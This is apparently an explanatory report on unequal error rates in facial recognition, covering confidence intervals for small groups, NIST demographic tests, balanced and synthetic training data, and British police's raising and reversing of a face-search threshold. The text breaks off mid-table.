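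The formula gives a standard error of zero when there are no errors, so statisticians use the rule of three instead. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate after n trials with no errors is therefore about 3/n. All three products in Gender Shades had a perfect score for lighter-skinned women in South Africa, but there were only about 27 of them, so the true error rate could have been as high as 11%. It takes about 300 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

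The study's main finding easily passes this kind of check. Microsoft's system misclassified 20.8% of about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives an interval of roughly 16% to 26% for its error rate. It made no errors on about 385 lighter-skinned men, which gives an upper bound of 0.8%.

Samples shrink quickly when groups are defined by several traits. Suppose a hospital tests a system for detecting a disease on 2,000 patients, of whom 12% are Black, half are women and a quarter are over 65. If these traits are independent, the test includes 30 older Black women. If 10% of them have the disease, the hospital has to estimate the group's false negative rate from three people.

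One response is to merge small groups. *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI* (Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues, 2025) used 376,357 records from an Irish healthcare organisation to predict which members would be dissatisfied. It divided people into ten groups by race, sex and age, with rare combinations merged into an "Other" group. Every group had at least 9,217 records, which made the figures reliable, including those for Black women aged 65 and over. But "Other" had one of the largest gaps in the original model. Its rate of favourable predictions was 44% of the rate for white men aged 65 and over, and the merged figure cannot show which of its members were affected.

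### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Evaluators often report no statistically significant difference between groups. This means that chance alone could plausibly have produced a gap as large as the one observed, but the true gap could still be large.

Suppose a system is wrong about 4 of 50 people in one group (8%) and 9 of 50 in another (18%). The difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 23. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, but the second group's error rate could be as much as 23 points higher. If the true rates were 10% and 20%, a test with 50 people in each group would miss the difference about seven times in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 200 people in each group.

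The smaller the test, the easier it is to find no significant difference. To support a claim of equality, testers need to decide beforehand the largest gap they would tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the error rate is about 5% and the limit is two points either way, this takes more than 900 people in each group, even if the measured gap is zero. The same caution applies when British police forces cite tests of their face-search software.

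A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it does not help if the recorded answers are biased or if the people tested are unlike those the system will serve. For example, members of parliament who pose for official portraits are easier to photograph than people walking past a camera. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, warn that people with unusual features, regular jobs or physical disabilities may be under-represented among volunteers, and that those who object most strongly to the technology are unlikely to take part.

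### A benchmark built with consent

Many later benchmarks consist of photographs that researchers copied from the internet without asking the people in them. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony AI's alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants consented, were paid and can withdraw at any time. They also reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone.

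Sony bought 28,703 photographs for about $308,500 and rejected nearly two-thirds of them, mostly because of poor quality, faulty consent or copyright forms, or signs that someone had submitted pictures of another person. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total comes to roughly $74 for each photograph in the final set, without counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it.

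Even with this effort, the benchmark has too few older people and too few people with lighter skin. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the plan was to include roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. Part of the reason for the shortage may be that suppliers paid more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which made it more profitable to submit someone else's photographs. The images Sony removed as suspicious were more likely to show older and lighter-skinned people, so removing them made the shortage worse.

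Dividing FHIBE by age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine photographs each. Since the main participants supplied about six photographs each on average, nine photographs may show only one or two people. Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people. They also applied a stricter test of significance as the number of comparisons grew, because with many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance. The stricter test reduces false alarms but makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect.

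They tested existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and locating parts of the body. Models tended to do best for people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They tended to do worst for people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern varied between models. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while another, MTCNN, did best on a group of women of African ancestry and worst on a group of European men. (The groups are defined by pronouns, so "men" here means people who use "he".)

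Two benchmarks can produce opposite results. Models that detect people in photographs were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on FACET, an older benchmark. Xiang and colleagues looked for an explanation in FHIBE's detailed labels and found that one of the models did worse when parts of the body were hidden. Among photographs in which most of the body was visible, accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. This suggests that pose and obstruction caused much of the gap, although it does not rule out a remaining gap.

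Face verification models, which check whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for women, apparently because women's hairstyles varied more between photographs. If that is right, developers could make models less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of women. Accuracy here means the share of genuine pairs a model accepts when its threshold is set separately for each group so that it accepts 0.1% of false pairs. Grother and colleagues criticise measures of this kind because they fix the false positive rate for every group, while most systems in use apply one threshold to everyone. Such measures would not reveal that a group gets far more false matches at that single threshold.

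Xiang and colleagues also tested two older models that link images with text. One of them, BLIP-2, was asked what crime a person had committed, and it produced toxic replies more often when the person was of African or Asian ancestry.

FHIBE probably makes models look better than they would in ordinary use, because its subjects are usually close to the camera and near the centre of the picture. Hutiri and Hoag state that its terms forbid using it to evaluate law-enforcement tools or to predict a person's gender, which would rule out repeating the Gender Shades test with it.

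### Who decides which group a person belongs to?

Measuring errors by group requires a group label for each person, and the right label depends on the question. Racial categories change over time and between countries, and people in the same category can have very different skin colours. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type partly for these reasons and because many cameras' default settings expose lighter skin better.

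Skin type is not a substitute for ancestry, however. In FHIBE, gaps were much larger between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one. Gaps are likely to grow somewhat as groups get smaller, because small groups vary more by chance, but the significance tests should have removed part of that effect.

Three of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk, cover people usually seen as white, leaving three for everyone else. Lighting also affects how skin looks in a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru combined the six types into two groups partly so that labeling someone one type too high or too low would usually not matter, but this treats types IV to VI as the same.

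Observers can also be wrong about a person's gender or ancestry, and some people object to strangers guessing. FHIBE avoids this by asking the participants, but nobody can check their answers, and the higher payments for some groups gave people a reason to lie. Self-description may be the wrong measure for some purposes. For example, a photo taken under a street lamp depends more on how someone's skin looks in that light than on their usual skin tone, so FHIBE records both natural and apparent skin tone.

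Mistakes in group labels usually make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a test set has 9,500 people from a group with 1% error and 500 from a group with 20% error, and annotators wrongly place 5% of the larger group in the smaller one. The smaller group now appears to have 975 members, nearly half of them mislabelled, and its measured error falls from 20% to 10.7%. Collecting more cases and labelling them the same way would make this estimate more precise but no less biased.

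## Why are facial recognition errors unequal, and does balanced training data fix them?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software on millions of photographs from government files. Most of this software is much more likely to confuse two people from West Africa or East Asia than two people from Eastern Europe. A common explanation is that developers trained it mostly on white faces. If so, training it on equal numbers of faces from each group should help, but experiments with this have had mixed results.

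### From a photograph to a match

A recognition system first finds the face in a photograph. A neural network then converts the face into a vector, a list of numbers that act as coordinates. Developers train the network on photographs labelled by person. Training moves the vectors for photographs of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart. The trained network also works on people who were not in the training photographs, because it has learned which features tend to distinguish faces.

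To compare two photographs, the system computes a similarity score from their vectors, x and y. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system reports a match if the score reaches the threshold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores are not probabilities. Developers choose their own scales, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person.

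Facial recognition has two main uses. One-to-one verification compares a photograph with one other, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. Its false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts as the same person. One-to-many search compares a photograph with every entry in a gallery, such as a police force's collection of mugshots. Its false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match, so it depends on the size of the gallery as well as on the software.

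The same kind of error can be trivial in one setting and serious in another. Someone whose phone fails to recognise them can try again. When a stadium checks tens of thousands of visitors against a list of banned people, almost nobody is on the list, and the false positives affect bystanders.

Some police searches use no similarity threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, for a person to review. Every search for someone who isn't in the database then produces false candidates, whatever group that person belongs to. Grother and colleagues note that gaps between groups in the software's false positive rate no longer matter in such searches, and the result depends on the reviewers, who also make mistakes.

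### Why closer vectors produce more false matches

A network trained on few faces from a group may not learn the features that tell the group's members apart, so their vectors end up close together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives an extreme example. A network whose training photographs included only one Black person would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and would be poor at distinguishing Black people from one another.

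Even a slight crowding of the vectors can have a large effect. Suppose the similarity scores for pairs of photographs of different people in group A are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In group B the standard deviation is the same but the mean is 0.1, because the vectors lie closer together. In both groups, pairs of photographs of the same person have a mean score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

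| Threshold | False match rate, group A | False match rate, group B | Same-person pairs missed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 2,070 | 0.35% |
| 0.53 | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 117,000 | 4.5% |

At a threshold of 0.43, group B gets 57 times as many false matches as group A. The ratio is large because the threshold is far into the tail of the bell curve, where a small shift changes the remaining area by a large factor. A test that measured only misses would show no difference between the groups. Raising the threshold to 0.53 lowers group B's false match rate to the rate group A had at 0.43, but the system then misses about 13 times as many genuine matches in both groups.

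Most systems cannot give each group its own threshold, because they have no means of adjusting themselves to the person in the photograph.

A search multiplies the chances of a mistake. If f is the false match rate and n is the number of gallery entries that could be confused with the person, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

which is roughly n × f when the result is small. NIST illustrates this with an imaginary gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A search for an absent woman returns a false match about 18% of the time, and a search for an absent man 0.8% of the time. Women get far more false matches even though they are a minority in the gallery.

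Balancing this gallery, with 50,000 entries from each sex, would raise women's false positive rate to 39% and lower men's to 0.5%. Women's rate would rise because the gallery would contain more women for the network to confuse. Balancing the training data, by contrast, may help a network tell women apart.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, had matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots of other people, and that a disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, when Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU replied that a product with an unsafe default and little guidance was itself a danger. Amazon also said that people of colour might have been overrepresented in the mugshots, which would have produced more false matches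 for members of Congress of colour. The test therefore can't show how much of the disparity came from the software and how much from the gallery of mugshots.

### NIST's 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from American mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The mugshots had race labels, but the other files recorded only country of birth, so the researchers used 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for ethnicity.

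False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 and sometimes by more. In the high-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had higher rates than men, though sex made less difference than race. Children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

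False negative rates varied less, usually by a factor of less than three, and the pattern depended more on the algorithm. Studies that measure only false negatives can therefore miss the largest gaps.

The most important exception was a number of algorithms developed in China, which had low false match rates for East Asian faces instead of high ones. In NIST's announcement, Patrick Grother, who led the study, called the results "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes". He also said that the study had not explored what caused the gaps.

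NIST designed its tests of one-to-many search to separate the algorithm's effect from the gallery's. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) describes a gallery of 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men, all of similar age. NIST set the threshold on searches for white men, then applied it to searches for Black men. It ran similar comparisons between men and women of the same race. Unequal numbers of gallery entries could not have caused a gap in these tests.

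In searches of FBI mugshots, NIST found higher false positive rates for African American women. But some algorithms showed no detectable gap, and these were among the most accurate, so at least some developers did not have to choose between accuracy and equal error rates.

### How large are the gaps now?

According to the Federation of American Scientists, error rates in NIST's one-to-one face recognition test fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. In January 2025, the best system missed only 0.13% of pairs showing the same person, at a threshold that allowed about one false match per 33,000 comparisons.

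The relative gaps have remained large. NIST's tables from March 2025 give false match rates for 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. The Federation of American Scientists calculated most of the ratios below from those tables. The last row, for an algorithm by the company Innovatrics, comes from a chart in NIST's guide to its results.

| Software | Groups compared | Ratio of false match rates |
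|---|---|---|
| Best performer, March 2025 | West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35–50 | 358 |
| Best performer, March 2025 | West Africans and Eastern Europeans | 17 |
| Average of the ten best | West Africans and Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Average of the ten best | Women and men | 4.6 |
| Average of the ten best | People over 65 and people aged 20–35 | 2.9 |
| Innovatrics 011 | Nigerian women over 65 and Polish men aged 20–35 | About 220 |

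The best performer's false match rate was about 1 in 50 for the worst-served group. At that rate, a search for an older West African woman in a gallery of 35 other women from the same group would be more likely than not to return a false match. An operator running searches would normally set a much stricter threshold than the one in this test, but doing so does not necessarily shrink the ratio of false match rates between groups.

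In NIST's September 2026 update of its one-to-one results, the ranking of the leading systems had changed, but the gaps between groups persisted (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

Error rates also remain unequal when algorithms search for a face in a gallery. NIST's current one-to-many test uses a gallery of 349,746 people from four regions and sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a match. In one result NIST highlights, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, which would mean that about 40% of searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery returned a match. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. NIST also points to an algorithm for which no group's rate was more than three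 times that of Eastern European women.

The first two ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery. The gallery has more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so the 200-fold gap in searches corresponds to a gap of about 60-fold per comparison. West African women are the smallest group, with well under half as many entries as Eastern European women. Their 19-fold gap in searches corresponds to a gap of about 50-fold per comparison, nearly as large as that for East Asian women. Their gap in searches would be larger in a gallery with more West African women.

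### How much do these ratios exaggerate?

A ratio between the best- and worst-served of 50 groups is always larger than a ratio between broader groups. Some of the 50 groups also have less data, so their estimates are noisier, and dividing one noisy estimate by another magnifies the noise. The average ratio of 23 between West Africans and Eastern Europeans is a better guide to the typical gap because it covers ten systems and every age range.

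Mistakes in government records could also inflate the false match rates. If a visa file gives the wrong name for a photograph, NIST may count a correct match as a false one, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries than others. They could distort a rate as low as 1 in 15,000, but they are much less likely to explain a rate of 1 in 50, because about one in 50 pairs labeled as different people would have to show the same person.

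Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that gaps between racial groups in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5, which is very different from what NIST found. But he said this in a private conversation, and his company has an interest in a low figure, so I would put much more weight on NIST's measurements. Those have limits too, because NIST tests with portraits and border photographs, while police often search with stills from security cameras.

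The ratio between two groups' error rates may matter little when errors are rare. If software makes one mistake in a billion comparisons for one group and two in a billion for another, the second group has twice the error rate but little to worry about. That view is reasonable for phone unlocking but less reassuring for searches, because at a false match rate of one in a million, most searches of a million-person gallery produce a false match. Accuracy also drops in poor conditions. When the leading mugshot system compared kiosk photographs with visa portraits, it missed about one genuine match in 30.

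Some companies have made more progress than others. The Federation of American Scientists followed eight companies that had submitted at least four versions of their software. Toshiba, Idemia and ROC reduced the error ratios between West Africans and Eastern Europeans, women and men, and old and young. SenseTime's gaps grew, and the other four companies had mixed results. Companies can evidently narrow these gaps, but better accuracy has not done so automatically.

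### False matches and misses have different causes

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false negatives mainly to the photograph. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin, and too much light can over-expose fair skin. A camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. In each case, the new photograph looks less like the stored one, so the similarity score falls.

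The 2019 results fit this explanation. In the mugshots, which police take with equipment designed to work well for people of all races, Black and white Americans had the lowest false negative rates. In the border photographs, which officers take quickly and in worse conditions, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others, especially if they were older. The comparison can't isolate the effect of photography, because travellers and people under arrest also differ in many other ways.

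False matches occur even with excellent photographs. NIST says they can arise when a group is under-represented in the training data, which leaves its members' vectors too close together. Its 2025 guide adds that developers have not trained their software to make false positive rates equal. NIST also says that blurred or badly lit photographs may widen or narrow the gap in false matches, depending on the algorithm.

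A border agency could reduce missed matches among dark-skinned and very tall travellers by installing better lights and adjustable cameras, without changing its software. This would probably not fix the gap in false matches. More varied training data might reduce that gap, but it cannot restore detail that the camera did not record.

### Experiments with the training mix

The algorithms developed in China are the best evidence that training data matters in commercial software. Nearly the same tests on the same photographs gave opposite results for East Asian faces depending on where the developers worked. The Federation of American Scientists mentions a similar 2011 finding that Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian ones, and considers differences in training data the likely cause.

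However, companies in China and the United States differ in more than their training data. A developer in China probably also chooses between versions of a model using test photographs with many East Asian faces. Idrissi and colleagues found, using other kinds of images, that how developers choose a model can matter more for small groups than how they train it. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers have to change the training mix and keep everything else the same.

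Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer tested how the ratio of men to women in training data affects accuracy in *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020). They trained 42 models with one network design, covering every combination of seven ratios, three training objectives and two collections of photographs, and tested them on three further collections. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy. The gap was smallest with an unequal mix, but that mix did not give the best accuracy for women, for men or overall.

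This is hard to reconcile with the idea that facial recognition makes more errors on women simply because developers trained it on too few images of them. Something about the photographs may make women harder to recognise, such as the more varied hairstyles that Xiang and colleagues noticed.

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found that models trained only on African faces showed less racial bias than models trained on a balanced set. Mixes with a larger share of African faces also gave more equal results than the balanced set did. One possible reason is that these networks had the most trouble telling African faces apart, so they needed more than an equal share of African examples.

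The gap between groups can also shrink because errors rise for the group that had fewer, so anyone choosing a training mix needs each group's error rate as well as the gap. Gwilliam and colleagues also found that adding photographs of people already in the training set, instead of new people, could raise accuracy for every racial group. If so, counting only people or only photographs is a poor way to measure how well a dataset represents a group.

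A dataset with equal numbers of faces from each group may still be skewed in other ways. BUPT-Balancedface, a widely used training set, contains equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces. Later analysis showed that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures, apparently by accident. Photographs from websites in different countries may be cropped differently or taken with different cameras, and a network can learn from these differences as readily as from the faces.

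The four categories are also arbitrary. "Asian" could be one group or several, and many people belong to more than one category. If most of the Asian faces were Chinese, for example, the dataset could be balanced by its own labels and still have few Vietnamese or Korean faces. Balancing across smaller groups would require more detailed labels, but the largest training sets contain millions of photographs that nobody has reliably labelled by ancestry.

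Developers can also reduce the gap without changing the data. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2023), Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues searched automatically for network designs and training settings that were both accurate and fair. On CelebA and VGGFace2, another large collection of celebrity photographs, the best designs they found outperformed other accurate networks on both measures, and also outperformed existing methods for reducing bias. Since the training photographs were the same, the usual designs must have caused part of the gap. It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial products, whose makers rarely disclose their designs or data.

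In one-to-many search, some developers also adjust each similarity score according to how the photograph compares with the rest of the gallery. If a face looks fairly similar to thousands of entries, a high score against one of them is weaker evidence of a match, so the system can lower it. This may be how some algorithms keep false positive rates nearly equal across groups, although NIST does not say so. One-to-one verification has no gallery, so it cannot use this method.

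### Synthetic faces

Real photographs are expensive to collect with consent, so some researchers train recognisers on pictures from image generators, which can produce any number of faces from any group. The generator first creates a face for each imaginary person, then produces more pictures of that face with different lighting, poses and expressions.

Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Investigation of Accuracy and Bias in Face Recognition Trained with Synthetic Data*. They used two text-to-image generators, Flux.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, to create FairFaceGen, a demographically balanced dataset of synthetic faces. They then compared recognisers trained on it with recognisers trained on real datasets with the same number of people.

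The balanced synthetic data showed promise for reducing racial bias, particularly the faces generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5. But on the two most demanding benchmarks, models trained on the synthetic data were less accurate than those trained on real photographs. Both accuracy and fairness depended heavily on the number and quality of the images generated for each imaginary person.

The difference between the two generators is a reason to be cautious about synthetic data. Developers can generate equal numbers of faces from every group, but they cannot be sure that the faces vary equally within each group. A generator trained on few African faces might produce thousands of supposedly different people who look too much alike. The recogniser would then train on equal numbers of faces but get less information about how African faces differ, and this could be harder to notice than a shortage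 of African faces in the original data.

### How much of the gap does balance remove?

There is no single percentage for how much balanced training data reduces the inequality in facial recognition errors. Companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot retrain the leading systems on a different mix of faces. Academic experiments use smaller datasets and measure bias in different ways, so their results are hard to combine.

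I think balancing the training data can remove much of the racial gap in errors when a group is badly under-represented. The low false match rates for East Asian faces in algorithms from China are hard to explain otherwise. But going from a moderate imbalance to exactly equal numbers helps much less reliably, and a group that is harder to recognize may need more than an equal share. Balance alone appears to do little about the gap between the sexes. Developers who want equal false match rates probably have to measure those rates and train for them directly, rather than rely on balanced data.

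Organisations that buy face-recognition software usually cannot retrain it. NIST advises them to find out which group has the highest false positive rate and set the threshold for that group. This protects the people most at risk of a false match, but it makes the system miss more of the people it is supposed to find, as happened when British police raised their threshold.

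## What happened when British police raised the match threshold to reduce bias?

In September 2024 British police chiefs learned that their national face-search software returned more false matches in searches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. They raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The next month they reversed the decision because forces complained that the software was giving them too few leads.

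The software searches the Police National Database, which contains about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Officers submit a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, phone or doorbell, and the software lists the people who look most similar. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, provides the software. According to its *Summary* (2025) of the software's test results, police run about 25,000 searches a month. A trained user and an investigator must both check any match and look for other evidence before acting on it.

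A false match in this kind of search harms someone in the database, who may come under suspicion for a stranger's crime.

### The test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results for the software, which comes from the company Cognitec. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. It placed one mugshot-style picture of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 of each sex from three ethnic groups: Asian, Black and White. ("Asian" here covers people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds, so the results are not comparable with NIST's for East Asia.)

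The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteers' other pictures, including selfies and phone photographs. It also ran 3,914 searches that left out the volunteer's stored picture, to imitate searches for people who are not in the database.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns candidates in every search for someone who isn't in the database. The table covers four thresholds. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person among the top two matches.

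| False positives / correct identifications | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% / 99.7% | 0.04% / 98.7% | 0.0% / 96.9% | 0.0% / 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% / 100% | 4.0% / 99.4% | 0.2% / 99.2% | 0.0% / 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% / 99.8% | 5.5% / 99.2% | 0.6% / 96.8% | 0.0% / 86.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% / 99.7% | 9.9% / 99.4% | 1.2% / 98.0% | 0.0% / 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% / 99.9% | 0.4% / 98.9% | 0.0% / 95.3% | 0.0% / 83.0% |

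At a threshold of 0.80, the software found people from all three ethnic groups almost equally often, but its false positive rates differed widely. Nearly one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a match, compared with one in 250 for Black men and almost none for White people. The false positive rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

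The exact ratios are uncertain. The White rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which suggests that it comes from a single false match. The Black rate is about 140 times the White rate, but one more false match for a White volunteer would have roughly halved that ratio. The gap itself is not in doubt, because even if the true White rate were ten times higher, the Black rate would still be about 14 times the White rate.

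At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives, but a new gap appeared between racial groups in correct identifications. The software missed 2.1% of Asian people, 8.7% of White people and 13.1% of Black people who were in the database. When it misses a guilty person, the victim of the crime is the one who loses out. Police also use the system to identify missing and dead people, who are served worse when it misses them.

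### Why the ratio grew as the errors fell

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cut the false positive rate for Black people to about a ninth of its earlier level and the rate for White people to about a 290th. The gap between the two rates shrank from 39 percentage points to 5.5, but the Black rate went from about 4 times the White rate to about 140 times.

This follows from the shape of the scores. If wrong matches tend to score lower for one group, the upper tail of that group's scores runs out sooner as the threshold rises. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, whose means differ by δ, the ratio of their heights at threshold t is

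exp(δ(t − m) / σ²)

where m is the midpoint between the two means. The ratio grows exponentially with t, and the ratio of the areas beyond the threshold grows in a similar way. In the earlier example with group means of 0 and 0.1, raising the threshold from 0.43 to 0.53 cut false matches in both groups but took the ratio from 57 to nearly 150.

A campaigner who quotes ratios and a police chief who quotes percentage points can therefore describe the same change in opposite ways. For people at risk of a false match, the false positive rate matters more than the ratio between groups. A Black woman in the database is much less likely to be falsely matched at a threshold of 0.80 than at 0.70, even though her disadvantage relative to a White woman is greater. The National Physical Laboratory also notes that a higher threshold increases the relative imbalance but reduces false positives for every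 group.

### The decision and its reversal

The Home Office had the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones. The public found out in December 2025. Days later, the journalists Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to show what police had done in the meantime, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

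The documents came from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces. After learning of the bias in September 2024, the council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was now giving results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the order the following month. In the documents, the council accepted that the higher threshold had significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but said it had also significantly affected police work.

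Neither side has shown how many of the lost matches were correct, and the case for the reversal depends heavily on that number. Suppose, at one extreme, that the higher threshold produced no false matches and found 92% of the people who were in the database, as a threshold of 0.90 did in the laboratory. If 14 of every 100 searches returned a match, then only about 15 of the 100 people were in the database. About 41 of the 56 searches that used to return a match would have returned only the wrong people, and police would have lost almost nothing of value by raising the threshold.

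If all 56 were correct, the higher threshold would have missed 42 of the people the lower one found, or three-quarters.

The true figure is probably well inside these limits. Police often search with blurred stills, which lower the scores of correct matches, so the higher threshold must have removed some correct matches. But the national database is about 100 times the size of the laboratory's, which gives each search far more chances of a false match. Police could have settled the question by checking a sample of the lost matches against the outcomes of their investigations.

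The police's main defence is that people, not software, decide whom to investigate. The council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, though nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match. *Facial Recognition Technology*, a March 2026 letter from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights to the Home Secretary, raised allegations that facial recognition errors had led to wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities. It cited a newspaper report about an Asian man arrested over a burglary 100 miles away. The letter does not establish which system produced each match.

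Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that false matches waste police time. The campaign group Liberty, in *Facial recognition*, called on the government to stop the technology's expansion until there were stronger safeguards. The deputy head of the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

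Police have not disclosed the threshold they returned to, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds more than 99% of people in the database. In the laboratory's tests, that rate was 99.0% at 0.80 and 99.5% at 0.75. If the Home Office's figure comes from the same tests, the setting is probably 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%.

### Would a separate threshold for each group work?

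One compromise is to raise the threshold only for the groups with the most false positives. The laboratory did not test this, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of using 0.80 for White subjects and 0.85 for Black subjects.

| Rule | White, false positives | White, correct identifications | Black, false positives | Black, correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for everyone | 0.04% | 98.7% | 5.5% | 99.2% |
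| 0.85 for everyone | 0.0% | 96.9% | 0.6% | 96.8% |
| 0.80 for White, 0.85 for Black | 0.04% | 98.7% | 0.6% | 96.8% |

Compared with a single threshold of 0.80, separate thresholds would prevent 49 false positives per 1,000 searches for Black people who are not in the database, but would miss 24 more matches per 1,000 searches for Black people who are. Results for White people would not change. Compared with a single threshold of 0.85, the only real benefit would be 18 more correct identifications per 1,000 searches for White people.

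A single threshold for "Black subjects" would mostly protect women from false positives while making the software worse at finding men. Black women would get 87 fewer false positives per 1,000 searches and 14 more misses. Black men would get only 4 fewer false positives, because they had few to begin with, and 36 more misses. Separate thresholds for Black men and Black women would avoid this, but each would be based on data from only 50 or 60 volunteers.

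A higher threshold suits Asian subjects much better. Raising theirs from 0.80 to 0.85 would prevent 38 false positives per 1,000 searches and cause only 2 more misses. Their scores seem to be higher for both correct and incorrect matches, as group B's were in the blood-test example, so a higher threshold mostly corrects for the shift.

Police would also have to decide whose ethnicity sets the threshold. The person in a security-camera still is unknown, so an officer or other software would have to guess their ethnicity, and the guesses would be least accurate on the poorest pictures. Using the ethnicity in each stored custody record would be easier, and the threshold would then depend on the ethnicity of the person a false match could harm. However, some records would have a missing or wrong ethnicity, and the laboratory published no separate rates for people of mixed ethnicity.

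Thresholds that suit the laboratory's clear photographs may not suit blurred ones, and the laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures. A rule that explicitly requires a closer match for one ethnic group than another would also need to survive a challenge under anti-discrimination law.

### Whose photographs police search

False matches usually come from the same group as the person in the submitted picture. If police search for more people from one group, more members of that group in the database will come under suspicion, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

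The National Physical Laboratory estimated the size of this effect by reweighting its searches. It first gave each group an equal number of searches, then matched the mix of groups to recent arrests in England and Wales. The table shows which groups the top-ranked false matches came from at a threshold of 0.70.

| | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
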